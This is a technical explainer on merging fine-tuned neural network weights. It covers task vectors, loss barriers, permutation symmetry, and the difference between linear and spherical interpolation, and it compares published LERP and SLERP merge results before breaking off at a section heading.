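# Merging fine-tuned neural networks by interpolating their weights: linear and spherical methods, and what happens when the parents' skills conflict

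## Fine-tuned models, a shared base, and why their weights can be averaged

Model merging combines two or more trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine a network's output for each input. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights over many steps. Each step measures the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

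Most current models go through at least two stages of training. Pretraining runs for a long time on a large, general collection of text or images and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues from the base model's weights on a smaller collection chosen for one domain or task, such as medical questions or traffic signs. A developer who wants one model for medicine and another for programming can fine-tune both from the same base. Merging computes a single network, the merged model, from the weights of these two networks, which are called its parents or specialists.

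A parent has the same architecture as its base, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Subtracting the base from the parent, position by position, gives the task vector:

τ = θ_parent − θ_base

Here θ stands for the full list of a network's weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.53 in the parent, the matching entry of the task vector is +0.03. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the term and treated the vector as a thing to scale, add and subtract:

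θ_new = θ_base + λτ

With λ = 1 the formula returns the parent exactly, and with λ between 0 and 1 it gives a point between the base and the parent. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on small language models for finance and Thai, explains that a weighted average of several parents equals the base plus the same weighted average of their task vectors, provided the proportions add up to one. Averaging two parents equally therefore adds half of each task vector to the base.

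Merging is easy to confuse with an ensemble, which also draws on several networks but averages their outputs and leaves their weights alone. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, write f(x, θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. An ensemble of k networks then computes

(1/k) Σ f(x, θᵢ)

while a merge computes

f(x, (1/k) Σ θᵢ)

The ensemble runs all k networks on every input, so its compute grows with k, while the merged network takes as much compute as a single network. If f were linear in its weights, the two expressions would be equal, but neural networks are far from linear, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that the merged network behaves like any of its parents.

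Routing, which sends each input to one of the parents or mixes their outputs differently for each input, also keeps the parents intact, but it requires storing all of them. The most direct alternative is to train one model on all the parents' data, which requires access to that data and another training run. A merge needs only the weight files. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026, doctoral thesis, Sapienza University of Rome) notes that people who merge public models often have no access to the training data, and that they can merge on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor.

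### Why averaging two networks normally ruins both

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. In a small example, network A has one input x, two hidden units (intermediate values computed on the way to the output) and one output. Unit 1 gives x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and unit 2 gives −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The output is unit 1 minus unit 2, which always equals x. Network B is the same network with the two units swapped, so it also always returns x. The weight leading into unit 1 is +1 in A and −1 in B, which averages to 0. The weight leading into unit 2 and both outgoing weights also average to 0, so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

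Full-sized networks have the same problem many times over. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the general rule. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and offsets leading into a hidden layer, W₂ the weights leading out of it, and P a matrix that reorders the layer's units. Then the replacements

W₁ → P W₁,  b₁ → P b₁,  W₂ → W₂ Pᵀ

change where every unit sits and leave the network's function exactly as it was. A modest three-layer network with 512 units per layer has about 10^3498 such renumberings, and ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has about 10^55109. For comparison, Ainsworth and colleagues put the atoms in the observable universe at 10^82. Two networks that start from different random weights settle on numberings that have nothing to do with each other, so unit 17 in one and unit 17 in the other will usually compute different things, and their average computes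 neither.

Researchers measure the damage along the straight line between the two networks. At each point on the line they build the interpolated network and record its loss. The loss barrier is the highest value on the line minus the average of the two ends:

max over t in [0, 1] of L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Two networks are linearly mode connected when this barrier is close to zero. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made the measure standard in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They used classification error instead of loss, tested 30 evenly spaced points, and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

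Their first experiment showed that starting two networks from the same random weights was usually not enough for averaging to work after training. They made two copies of one randomly initialised network, so the units were numbered identically, and trained both on the same data, changing only the random order and alteration of the training images. For every network except a small one that reads handwritten digits, averaging the weights of the two trained copies raised the error to the level of random guessing. Early training is apparently so sensitive to chance that the two copies assign work to their units differently, or end up in separate low-loss regions for some other reason.

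### What a shared base changes

Frankle and colleagues then trained the network for a while before making the copies. The barrier vanished once a small ResNet on the CIFAR-10 image set had completed 3% of its training, and once ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet had completed about 20%. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have produced this result by itself. So for two of the smaller networks, the team also gave each copy a full-length training run, no matter when it was made. The barriers came out the same, so they depended on the state of the network when it was copied.

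Fine-tuning from a shared base is the extreme case of this situation, because the networks split only after all of pretraining. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested it in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They fine-tuned two copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on the same new task and measured performance along the line between the two sets of weights. The tasks included chest X-rays and quick hand-drawn sketches, which look little like ImageNet photographs. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks, but clear barriers between networks trained on the same tasks from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights.

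The fine-tuned pairs also lay closer together. On clip-art images, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 178, against 822 for two trained from scratch. On the X-rays the gap was much smaller, 200 against 255, so distance alone probably does not explain the missing barrier. The features inside the networks may be more informative. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the first block of layers scored 0.82 between two fine-tuned X-ray networks and 0.009 between two trained from scratch. Pretraining has already set which unit does what, and fine-tuning mostly leaves that arrangement in place. Crisostomi gives this fixed arrangement as only part of the reason that models fine-tuned from the same base connect so easily.

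If two networks don't share a base, one can try to repair the numbering afterwards. The quickest method of Ainsworth and colleagues reorders network B's units to bring its weights as close as possible to A's. It solves for one layer at a time with the others held fixed and repeats until nothing changes, which takes from seconds to a few minutes. Another method runs data through both networks and pairs the units that respond alike. After realignment, Ainsworth and colleagues could interpolate between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier. On ImageNet a much smaller barrier remained. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no renumbering can connect, though ordinary training doesn't find solutions of this kind. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found that the method reduced performance much more than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported.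 Realignment is therefore a partial remedy, and practical merging relies almost entirely on parents with a common base.

### Same task, then different tasks

The absence of a barrier at first mainly interested people who study how training works. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that scores best on held-out data, and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues put the finding to practical use by averaging in the weights of the discarded versions too, and called the result a model soup.

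"Model soups" (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, 72 times on ImageNet. The best single version classified 80.38% of test images correctly. A plain average of all 72 scored slightly lower, at 79.97%, because some of the runs had gone badly. The greedy soup, which adds versions to the average from best to worst and keeps each one only if held-out accuracy does not fall, reached 81.03%. On five test sets whose images differ in style or source from ImageNet, the greedy soup averaged 50.75%, against 47.83% for the best single version. The same method applied to a larger model reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record in 2022.

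These gains are real but small, and they come from an easy setting for averaging. Every ingredient had learned the same task from the same data, so any point between them could still perform that task. Averaging could cancel some of the random variation between training runs without putting that ability at risk.

Ilharco and colleagues gave up that protection. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including car models, textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs and house numbers, then added the task vectors together, choosing the scale λ on held-out data. Models merged from two tasks kept an average of 98.9% of the matching specialists' accuracy, and the best model merged from all eight kept 91.2%. This is still a large gain over the base model. The smallest CLIP model in the study averaged 48.3% accuracy on the eight tasks before fine-tuning, while its specialists averaged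 90.2%.

The same paper showed that subtracting a task vector can weaken the behavior it was trained on. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Adding a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction came from the direction of the change, not from disturbing the weights in general.

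The eight image tasks were still a fairly easy test of merging. Their task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with the largest overlaps between related tasks, such as the two that involve reading digits. Each task also had its own images and labels, so no parent had learned to contradict another about the same image. Parents with different skills are harder to merge, especially when they were trained to give incompatible answers to the same kind of question.

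### How widely developers use merging

According to Crisostomi, companies mostly merge versions of one model trained for the same task, while the open-source community mostly merges public models with different specialities. For example, someone might merge a model good at code with one good at Japanese, hoping the result can program from Japanese instructions. By his count, roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, are merges. The leaderboard is a skewed sample, though, because few ways of producing an entry take less compute than merging.

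Merges are less prominent on the site as a whole. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it passed two million public models in 2025. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million of them by their recorded parents and found merges considerably rarer than fine-tunes and other derivatives. Merges are more prominent among language models. In a July 2025 snapshot, Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, counted 22,928 recorded links from text-generating parents to fine-tuned models, 11,594 to merges and 10,487 to compressed copies. Each merge has at least two parents and can account for several links, so there are fewer merged models than links to them. All these counts are also incomplete, because fewer than 30% of models on the site name a parent, according to *We Should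 Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

Developers report merging weights at several stages of building a model. *A X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model that is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints (saved states) from pretraining, with more weight on the later ones. The checkpoints span only about 8 billion tokens (word fragments) of training and lie close together, and the average consistently outperformed each of them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports small gains, mostly in German, from a similar method, but its developers kept an unmerged checkpoint as their reference and treated the averages as experiments.

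Averaging neighbouring checkpoints is even safer than making a model soup. Merging parents with different skills is more ambitious. *Command A* (2025), the report on Cohere's business-oriented language model, credits a merging-based approach with bringing expert-level performance in diverse capabilities into a single model.

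## Linear and spherical interpolation, step by step

Linear interpolation, usually shortened to LERP, is the weighted average behind the merges described so far. For two parents A and B, every weight of the merged model is

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

The mixing weight t sets how far the merge lies from A towards B. At t = 0 the formula returns A, at t = 1 it returns B, and at t = 0.5 it returns their average. If a weight is 0.53 in A and 0.49 in B, a merge at t = 0.25 sets it to 0.52. In terms of task vectors, the same merge is θ_base + (1 − t)τ_A + tτ_B.

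Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc instead of a straight line. We can picture the parents as two arrows of equal length from the centre of a circle. The straight line between their tips cuts across the inside of the circle, so its midpoint is closer to the centre than either tip. The arc stays on the circle, so its midpoint lies in the same direction from the centre but farther out.

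### From animated rotations to language models

Ken Shoemake popularised SLERP in 1985 for computer animation. To turn an object smoothly from one orientation to another, an animator can describe each orientation with a quaternion, a list of four numbers. The quaternions that describe rotations all have length 1, so they form a sphere. A straight line between two of them leaves the sphere, and pushing its points back out makes the object turn faster in the middle of the movement than at the ends. SLERP follows the arc between them on the sphere and keeps the speed constant.

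Shoemake needed the sphere because only points on it represent rotations. Network weights don't have to lie on a sphere, since any list of weights makes a working network of some kind. But the formula holds in any number of dimensions, so a programmer can apply it to a few million weights. A GitHub user named Digitous did this in a script called LLM-SLERP-Merge. MergeKit, an open-source toolkit that Charles Goddard started, then made the method easy to use. Arcee AI's documentation for the toolkit now lists SLERP among fifteen ways to merge models.

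In *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit*, published in January 2024, Labonne called SLERP the most popular merging method. The tutorial's SLERP merge became the top-ranked model of its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but Labonne warned that some of the models it was derived from had probably been trained on the test questions.

### The algorithm

MergeKit merges networks tensor by tensor. A tensor is a block of weights that belong together, such as one matrix in one layer. For each tensor, SLERP goes through these steps:

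1. Flatten each parent's copy of the tensor into one long list of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns becomes a list of about 16.8 million.
2. Normalise both lists, dividing each by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares).
3. Multiply the matching entries of the normalised lists and add up the products. The sum is cos φ, the cosine of the angle between the parents.
4. If the cosine exceeds 0.9995, use LERP for this tensor and stop.
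5. Otherwise compute two factors, c_A = sin((1 − t)φ)/sin φ and c_B = sin(tφ)/sin φ.
6. Multiply the parents' original lists by these factors, add them, and fold the result back into the tensor's shape.

The sines need computing only once per tensor, so SLERP costs little more than LERP.

Step 4 is needed because sin φ approaches zero when the lists are nearly parallel, and step 5 would then divide one tiny number by another. FusionBench, another merging toolkit, documents a default cutoff of 0.9995 in its guide *Merge Large Language Models using SLERP*. The code in Coinfeeds' *SLERP For Model Merging* has the same default, which corresponds to an angle of about 1.8°.

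FusionBench applies the cutoff to the absolute value of the cosine, so the fallback also covers lists that point in nearly opposite directions. The two small networks in the previous section compute the same function with their units swapped, and their weights are exact negatives of each other, so there is no single shortest arc between them. The code averages them instead, which gives zero, as LERP does.

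### How far SLERP departs from LERP

The factors of LERP always add up to one, but those of SLERP usually add up to slightly more. The identity sin x + sin y = 2 sin((x + y)/2) cos((x − y)/2), with x = (1 − t)φ and y = tφ, gives

sin((1 − t)φ) + sin(tφ) = 2 sin(φ/2) cos((1 − 2t)φ/2)

Since sin φ = 2 sin(φ/2) cos(φ/2), dividing by sin φ leaves

c_A + c_B = s = cos((1 − 2t)φ/2) / cos(φ/2)

Taking s outside the brackets turns SLERP into a linear merge:

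SLERP(t) = s × [(1 − t′)θ_A + t′θ_B],  with t′ = sin(tφ) / (sin((1 − t)φ) + sin(tφ))

Every point on the arc is therefore s times a point on the straight line with a slightly different mixing weight. The scale factor s is never below 1, because (1 − 2t) lies between −1 and 1, which makes the cosine in the numerator at least as large as the one in the denominator. At t = 0.5 the mixing weight does not change, and SLERP equals the plain average divided by cos(φ/2).

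The shift is small at other values of t too. A merge at t = 0.25 has an effective mixing weight of 0.293 when the parents are 90° apart, 0.268 at 60° and 0.25002 at 2°.

To see what this means for fine-tuned models, suppose that a tensor of the base model has length 100. Fine-tuning has moved it a distance of 2 in each parent, in directions perpendicular to each other and to the base. With the base along the first axis, the parents are

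A = (100, 2, 0) and B = (100, 0, 2)

Each vector has length 100.02, and their cosine is 10,000/10,004, or about 0.9996. This is above the cutoff, so the code uses LERP and returns (100, 1, 1). True SLERP, at an angle of 1.6°, would return (100.01, 1.0001, 1.0001), which is the same vector scaled up by 0.01%, with nearly all of the extra length along the base. With either method, each parent's update enters the merge at about half strength.

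Larger updates widen the gap, but slowly. The table keeps the same set-up and changes only how far fine-tuning moved the parents.

| Length of each task vector, relative to the base | Angle between the parents | Extra length of SLERP over LERP at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6° | 0.01% (the code uses LERP) |
| 5% | 4.0° | 0.06% |
| 10% | 8.1° | 0.25% |
| 20% | 15.9° | 1.0% |
| 50% | 36.9° | 5.4% |

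If the task vectors are at right angles, fine-tuning has to move a tensor by more than about 2.2% of its length before the code uses spherical interpolation. If they partly agree, the angle between the parents' tensors is even smaller. Rounding can also hide the remaining difference between the linear and spherical results. Labonne's example merge uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%, so scaling a tensor by 0.01% would change only 1% to 3% of its stored weights.

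The angles between real parents are harder to establish, because papers on merging seldom report them. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict which merging method would suit a given pair of parents, using the cosine between the parents' whole weights as one input. They report how this cosine correlates with the success of each method, but not the cosines themselves. Their linear and spherical merges of the same parents scored noticeably differently on several tasks, which would be surprising if the parents were only a degree or two apart. Fine-tuning may have moved some of these models a long way, or the merging code may differ from the published formula.

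### Interpolating task vectors instead of whole weights

SLERP has a much larger effect when applied to the task vectors. The merge then interpolates between τ_A and τ_B along an arc and adds the result to the base weights.

In the example above, the task vectors (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) are at 90°, far from the cutoff. At t = 0.5 both factors are sin 45°/sin 90° = 0.707, and the merged tensor is (100, 1.41, 1.41). Each parent's update is scaled by 0.707 instead of LERP's 0.5, so the combined update has length 2, the same as each parent's own, instead of 1.41. On these same inputs, whole-weight SLERP and LERP gave practically indistinguishable results.

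At t = 0.5, task-vector SLERP equals the scaled sum of Ilharco and colleagues, λ(τ_A + τ_B), with λ = 1/(2 cos(φ/2)). SLERP sets λ from the angle φ between the task vectors, so it needs no held-out data. λ is 0.5 for parallel task vectors, as in a plain average, and 0.707 for perpendicular ones. The task vectors for the eight image tasks in the previous section were close to perpendicular, so those of other parents with unrelated skills may often be too.

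The rule becomes risky when task vectors oppose each other. λ reaches 1 at an angle of 120° and 1.93 at 150°, so at 150° the merge applies each parent's update at almost twice its trained strength. Most of the two updates cancels at that angle, and SLERP stretches the small remainder to the length of a full update, whether or not that remainder is useful.

The name SLERP does not always make clear whether a method merges whole weights or task vectors. In an ordinary SLERP merge in MergeKit, `base_model` is one of the two parents. Labonne's configuration lists two fine-tuned versions of the language model Mistral-7B and names one of them as `base_model`. It does not include the original Mistral-7B, so the software cannot compute task vectors and has to merge whole weights. Arcee AI offers task-vector SLERP under a separate name, NuSLERP, which accepts the pretrained base as an optional input.

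### What published SLERP merges compute

Research papers differ in the same way, and they also differ in how they treat the parents' lengths.

In *Querit-Reranker*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) merged versions of a model that sorts search results by relevance. They measured the angle between the whole weights and applied the two factors to the unnormalised weights. Labonne's tutorial uses the same procedure, which returns parent A exactly at t = 0.

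Bolton and colleagues also interpolated whole weights, but they normalised both parents first and rescaled the result to the average of the parents' lengths. This rescaling works well at t = 0.5, the only value they used. At t = 0, their formula would return a tensor with A's direction but the average length, so it would not exactly recover A.

In *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) merged two models after removing several layers from each. One parent was trained on mathematics and the other on general instructions. Their formula normalises the whole weights and doesn't rescale the result. Taken literally, it would give every merged tensor a length of 1, so a tensor of length 100 would shrink a hundredfold and the model would stop working. They ran their merges in MergeKit, so they presumably computed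 the version that Labonne describes.

Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, adapted models trained mainly on English to Bulgarian and German. They trained copies of a model on different slices of a dataset, merged them, and continued training from the merged model. Their formula is the only one of the four that interpolates between task vectors, which it leaves unnormalised.

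One of their results is hard to reconcile with that formula. Their SLERP and LERP merges had the same losses to three decimal places, both on Bulgarian text and on English text. If the task vectors had been perpendicular, the SLERP update would have been 41% longer than the LERP update, and the losses would almost certainly have differed. Perhaps the copies moved in nearly the same direction, since they trained on slices of one dataset, or perhaps the software merged whole weights instead of task vectors.

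How a method treats length hardly matters for whole weights, because both parents consist mostly of the base and so have almost equal lengths. It matters a great deal for task vectors, because one can be several times longer than the other if its parent trained longer or on more unusual data. The next table shows the result of merging two perpendicular task vectors of lengths 2 and 6 at t = 0.5.

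| Rule | A's part of the merged update (full strength 2) | B's part (full strength 6) | Length of the merged update |
|---|---|---|---|
| LERP | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| SLERP factors on the original task vectors | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4.47 |
| Normalise, then SLERP, then rescale to the average length | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| Normalise, then SLERP, without rescaling | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

With the original task vectors, B contributes three times as much as A, as it does under LERP. The merged update's length matches neither parent's, because SLERP preserves length only when the inputs have equal lengths. Normalising and rescaling makes the parents contribute equally by raising A's update to 141% of its trained strength and cutting B's to 47%. This might preserve a skill that needed only a small change to the weights, but it also magnifies any errors in A's update. When applied to whole weights with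 a base of length 100, LERP and the two middle rules agree on each parent's contribution to within 0.2%.

### Different mixing weights for different layers

A merge can use different values of t in different parts of the network. MergeKit lets users set t separately for tensors whose names match a filter. It also accepts a list of values for t, which it spreads over the layers, and it interpolates between the values.

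Labonne's tutorial includes a configuration of this kind, described there as classic. It sets t separately for each layer's attention weights, which combine information from different positions in the text, and its MLP weights, which process each position by itself. Over the model's 32 layers, t follows the list 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 1 for attention and 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0 for the MLP. All other tensors use 0.5.

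The lists mirror each other, so wherever attention is weighted towards one parent, the MLP is weighted equally towards the other. The merged model's first layer has parent A's attention and parent B's MLP, and the last layer has the reverse. Labonne gives no reason for these particular numbers.

Such a merge does not lie on the line between its parents. A barrier test with a single t for the whole network covers only that line, so it provides no evidence about a layer that combines one parent's attention with the other parent's MLP. Varying t within the network may produce a better or worse model, and the usual way to find out is to build the merge and test it. Bolton and colleagues point out that automated searches over such recipes also have to merge and evaluate repeatedly.

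Layer-specific merging can also use linear interpolation. Zhong and colleagues tried two linear versions on their search model. One replaced the final scoring part of a general-purpose parent with that of a parent specialised in one task. The other mixed only the scoring part and the top four layers, with a mixing weight of 0.2.

### Merging more than two models

LERP extends to any number of parents as long as their interpolation weights add up to one. SLERP takes only two endpoints, so the simplest way to extend it is to merge two parents, then merge the result with a third, and so on.

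Zhong and colleagues merged six checkpoints this way. At each step they set t to the new model's weight divided by the total weight so far, so three equal parents give t = 1/2 and then t = 1/3. Under LERP this rule reproduces the ordinary average exactly, in any order. Under SLERP the result can depend on the order. For example, with three perpendicular task vectors of equal length, the first two end up with factors of 0.612 each and the last with 0.5, so the last parent counts for less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, warn that chained SLERP may be sensitive to order for this reason.

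Using t = 0.5 at every step makes the order matter far more, even under LERP. In a chain of three models, the last counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. In a chain of four, the shares are one eighth, one eighth, one quarter and one half, in merge order.

Bolton and colleagues built their chains this way and tested the effect of order in three-way merges. On each specialist's own task, they measured how much of the gap between the other parents and the specialist the merged model closed. With the same sequence of methods, merging in the order chosen by their predictor closed more of the gap than merging in a random order, by 47 percentage points on programming, 21 on tasks that test the use of retrieved information, 16 on mathematics and 11 on multilingual questions. The unequal shares probably explain much of this, because the order decides which parent gets half of the merge.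 The experiment did not separate that effect from the effect of SLERP's curvature.

A tree of merges avoids the problem when the number of parents is a power of two. Merging four models in two pairs, and then merging the two results, gives each model a weight of one quarter under LERP. Labonne mentions hierarchical merging as a way to merge more than two models with SLERP, which takes only two at a time.

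Two other methods in MergeKit treat all the parents at once, so order has no effect. Multi-SLERP, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, normalises the parents and finds their weighted average direction. It then projects every parent onto a flat surface that touches the sphere at that direction, takes an ordinary weighted average there, and projects the average back onto the sphere. It multiplies the result by the weighted average of the parents' lengths. In the example with three perpendicular task vectors, each gets a factor of 0.577.

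The Karcher mean is the point on the sphere with the smallest sum of squared angles to all the parents. Software usually finds it by projecting the parents onto a flat surface at the current estimate, averaging them there, projecting the average back onto the sphere, and repeating from the new point until the estimate stops moving. Multi-SLERP amounts to a single round of this procedure. For two equally weighted parents, one round is enough, so both methods give the midpoint of the SLERP arc.

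MergeKit's Karcher method doesn't use a base model, so it averages whole weights. When the parents are only a few degrees apart, it should give nearly the same network as a plain average. Multi-SLERP accepts a base. In *NEXS Multi-SLERP Merges*, anjohn0077 published four merges of specialist models made this way, each from parents with a common base. Because Multi-SLERP normalises its inputs, merges like these behave as in the third row of the table above, where a parent with a small update can enter the merge at more than its trained strength.

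### What "preserving geometry" means

Guides and papers often recommend SLERP because it respects the geometry of the weights. FusionBench credits SLERP with maintaining "the angular relationships between model parameters" and links this to preserving what a model has learned. Thangarasa and colleagues write that linear interpolation can degrade performance by distorting the relationships between parameters.

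The formulas above do not support this contrast. If the merge applies the SLERP factors to the same unnormalised inputs, the SLERP and LERP versions of a tensor at t = 0.5 differ only by a scale factor, so the ratio between any two weights in the tensor is the same in both. At other values of t, LERP can match SLERP's direction by using a slightly different mixing weight. Some developers also believe the loss barrier is often lower along the arc than along the straight line. Any such advantage at t = 0.5 would have to come from the scale factors, which are very close to 1 when the parents are close together.

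Labonne gives a more concrete reason: linear interpolation can shorten vectors in high-dimensional spaces. Two random vectors with a million entries each are almost exactly perpendicular, so their average is about 29% shorter than either one. But parents fine-tuned from a common base are mostly identical, so averaging shortens them much less. The argument is strong only for task vectors, which can be close to perpendicular.

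Even where SLERP restores length, the effect on the network's output can be small. In a plain network without offsets, whose units pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, multiplying one layer's weights by 1.0001 multiplies the final output by 1.0001. Scaling a hundred layers this way increases the output by about 1%, and the highest-scoring option stays the same. Language models are more complicated, but they also rescale their internal values at every layer, which absorbs part of any such change.

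Nor does keeping the length keep the function. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units of the same kind and two outputs. In network A, input 1 feeds unit 1, which feeds output 1, and input 2 feeds unit 2, which feeds output 2, all with weights of 1. Network B has its two hidden units swapped, so it computes the same function. Written as matrices, the weights into the hidden layer are

A: [1 0; 0 1]  B: [0 1; 1 0]

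and the weights out of it are the same two matrices. Flattened, A and B are perpendicular and have equal length. SLERP at t = 0.5 fills both merged matrices with 0.707, and each matrix has exactly the length it had in the parents. For the input (1, 0), both parents return (1, 0), but the merged network returns (1, 1). It cannot tell its two inputs apart. LERP returns (0.5, 0.5) and fails in the same way.

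The choice of centre is another weakness. SLERP on whole weights preserves distance from the point where every weight is 0. *DeLERP*, which proposes a merging rule that handles direction and length separately, objects that nothing about a neural network makes this the right distance to preserve. Task-vector SLERP is easier to defend on this point because it preserves distance from the base model, which at least measures how much fine-tuning changed the weights.

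Both versions still count a change of a given size as equally important in every weight, which it isn't. Near a parent θ_A that has settled into a minimum of its loss, moving to another point θ raises that loss by approximately

½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H_A (θ − θ_A)

where the matrix H_A records how steeply the loss curves in each direction. A long step in a flat direction may cost almost nothing, while a short step in a steep direction can destroy a skill. A distance that reflected what the network does would have to include this curvature. SLERP uses only the weights themselves, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of step.

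## How spherical and linear merging compare when measured

Fine-tuned parents usually stay close to their common base, so LERP and SLERP on whole weights should give nearly the same network. Published scores mostly agree with this, although few of the studies were designed to test it. A fair comparison uses the same parents, benchmarks and mixing weight t for both methods. It also tests several values of t, because LERP at a badly chosen t can score lower than SLERP at a good one even if the arc itself makes no difference.

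### A medical merge from 2024

Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, merged two models derived from Llama-2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-weight language model. One parent, Meditron-7B, was further pretrained on medical text. The other was Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three medical tests and three general ones.

| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Meditron-7B | LERP merge | SLERP merge |
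|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE (US medical licensing questions) | 35.90 | 38.40 | 39.10 | 39.20 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 35.45 | 24.07 | 36.65 | 36.91 |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 73.40 | 71.40 | 75.60 | 75.60 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 44.20 | 40.20 | 46.76 | 46.84 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 55.40 | 54.50 | 58.66 | 58.67 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 46.37 | 33.06 | 48.44 | 47.97 |

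Both merges beat both parents on all six tests, scoring 0.7 to 3.3 points above the better parent. The two merges never differ by more than half a point. Goddard and colleagues write that SLERP appears to do best in the medical domain, but its lead is about one question out of 1,273 on USMLE and 11 out of 4,183 on MedMCQA. The linear merge is ahead on MMLU.

Goddard and colleagues also say that each method had its own settings, including how much each parent contributed, but they do not list the values. The two merges may therefore have mixed the parents in different proportions, which could account for all of the gap.

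The gains over the parents are larger, but Meditron was a weak parent. It scored 24.07% on MedMCQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Models that have only been pretrained often handle the format of test questions poorly, and the chat parent may have restored that ability without adding medical knowledge. Even so, the SLERP merge beat the chat model by 3.3 points on USMLE, so it probably kept some of what Meditron had learned.

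### Merging a model with its own source

Merging a fine-tuned model with the model it was fine-tuned from is easier. There is only one task vector, the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights, so no second parent's update can interfere with it. LERP multiplies this vector by t, which undoes part of the fine-tuning, and the developer has to decide how much to undo.

Many of SLERP's reported successes are of this kind. *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) describes a SLERP merge of Qwen2.5 instruction-following models with their own Portuguese fine-tunes. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (2026) cites strong results from using SLERP to merge a medical model back into its instruction-tuned source, as well as evidence that different merging strategies perform comparably at large scale.

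The most informative test of this case covers three mixing weights. In *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025) trained Salamandra-7b-instruct, a language model that covers 35 European languages, to answer questions about images. The image data was all in English, and a model trained on it alone answered mostly in English even when the question was in another language. Adding multilingual text to the training reduced the problem. To reduce it further, the team interpolated the language part of the trained model with the original Salamandra and left the image-processing parts unchanged.

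In the table, language fidelity is the percentage of image captions written in the language of the request, averaged over German, Spanish, French, Dutch and Russian. The vision score is the average of four English tests of image understanding.

| Share of the original Salamandra in the merge | Language fidelity, LERP | Language fidelity, SLERP | Vision score, LERP | Vision score, SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
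| 0% (no merge) | 82.4 | 82.4 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| 25% | 86.0 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 52.7 |
| 50% | 94.2 | 94.9 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| 75% | 99.4 | 99.5 | 34.7 | 34.8 |

Raising the original model's share from 25% to 75% lowers the vision score by about 18 points. Switching from linear to spherical interpolation changes the score by less than 0.1 at every share. The choice of t therefore affects image understanding about two hundred times as much as the choice of path.

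SLERP has a small lead in language fidelity at all three shares. Most of the lead at 25% comes from Russian, where SLERP scored 66.3 and LERP 63.6, while LERP was slightly ahead in French. SLERP's lead at every share suggests a real effect, but there was only one merge for each setting, and the lead nearly disappears at 75%, where both methods are close to the maximum. Pikabea and colleagues treat the two methods as almost interchangeable, describing their principal merged model as a linear interpolation in the main text and as the spherical one in the appendix.

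Copies of one model trained on different parts of the same dataset are also easy to merge. Alexandrov and colleagues, whose SLERP and LERP merges had matching losses, also compared the two methods on benchmarks. They adapted Llama-3-8B to Bulgarian by training copies on four slices of data, two at a time, and merging them. The final model averaged 51.88 on Bulgarian benchmarks and 66.80 on English ones with SLERP, and 51.98 and 66.65 with LERP. The team chose SLERP for the rest of the study because of its "slightly better scores", although it was 0.15 points ahead in English and 0.10 behind in Bulgarian. Merging four copies at once instead of two lowered the Bulgarian average by about 0.6, several times the difference between SLERP and LERP.

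### Specialists trained for different tasks

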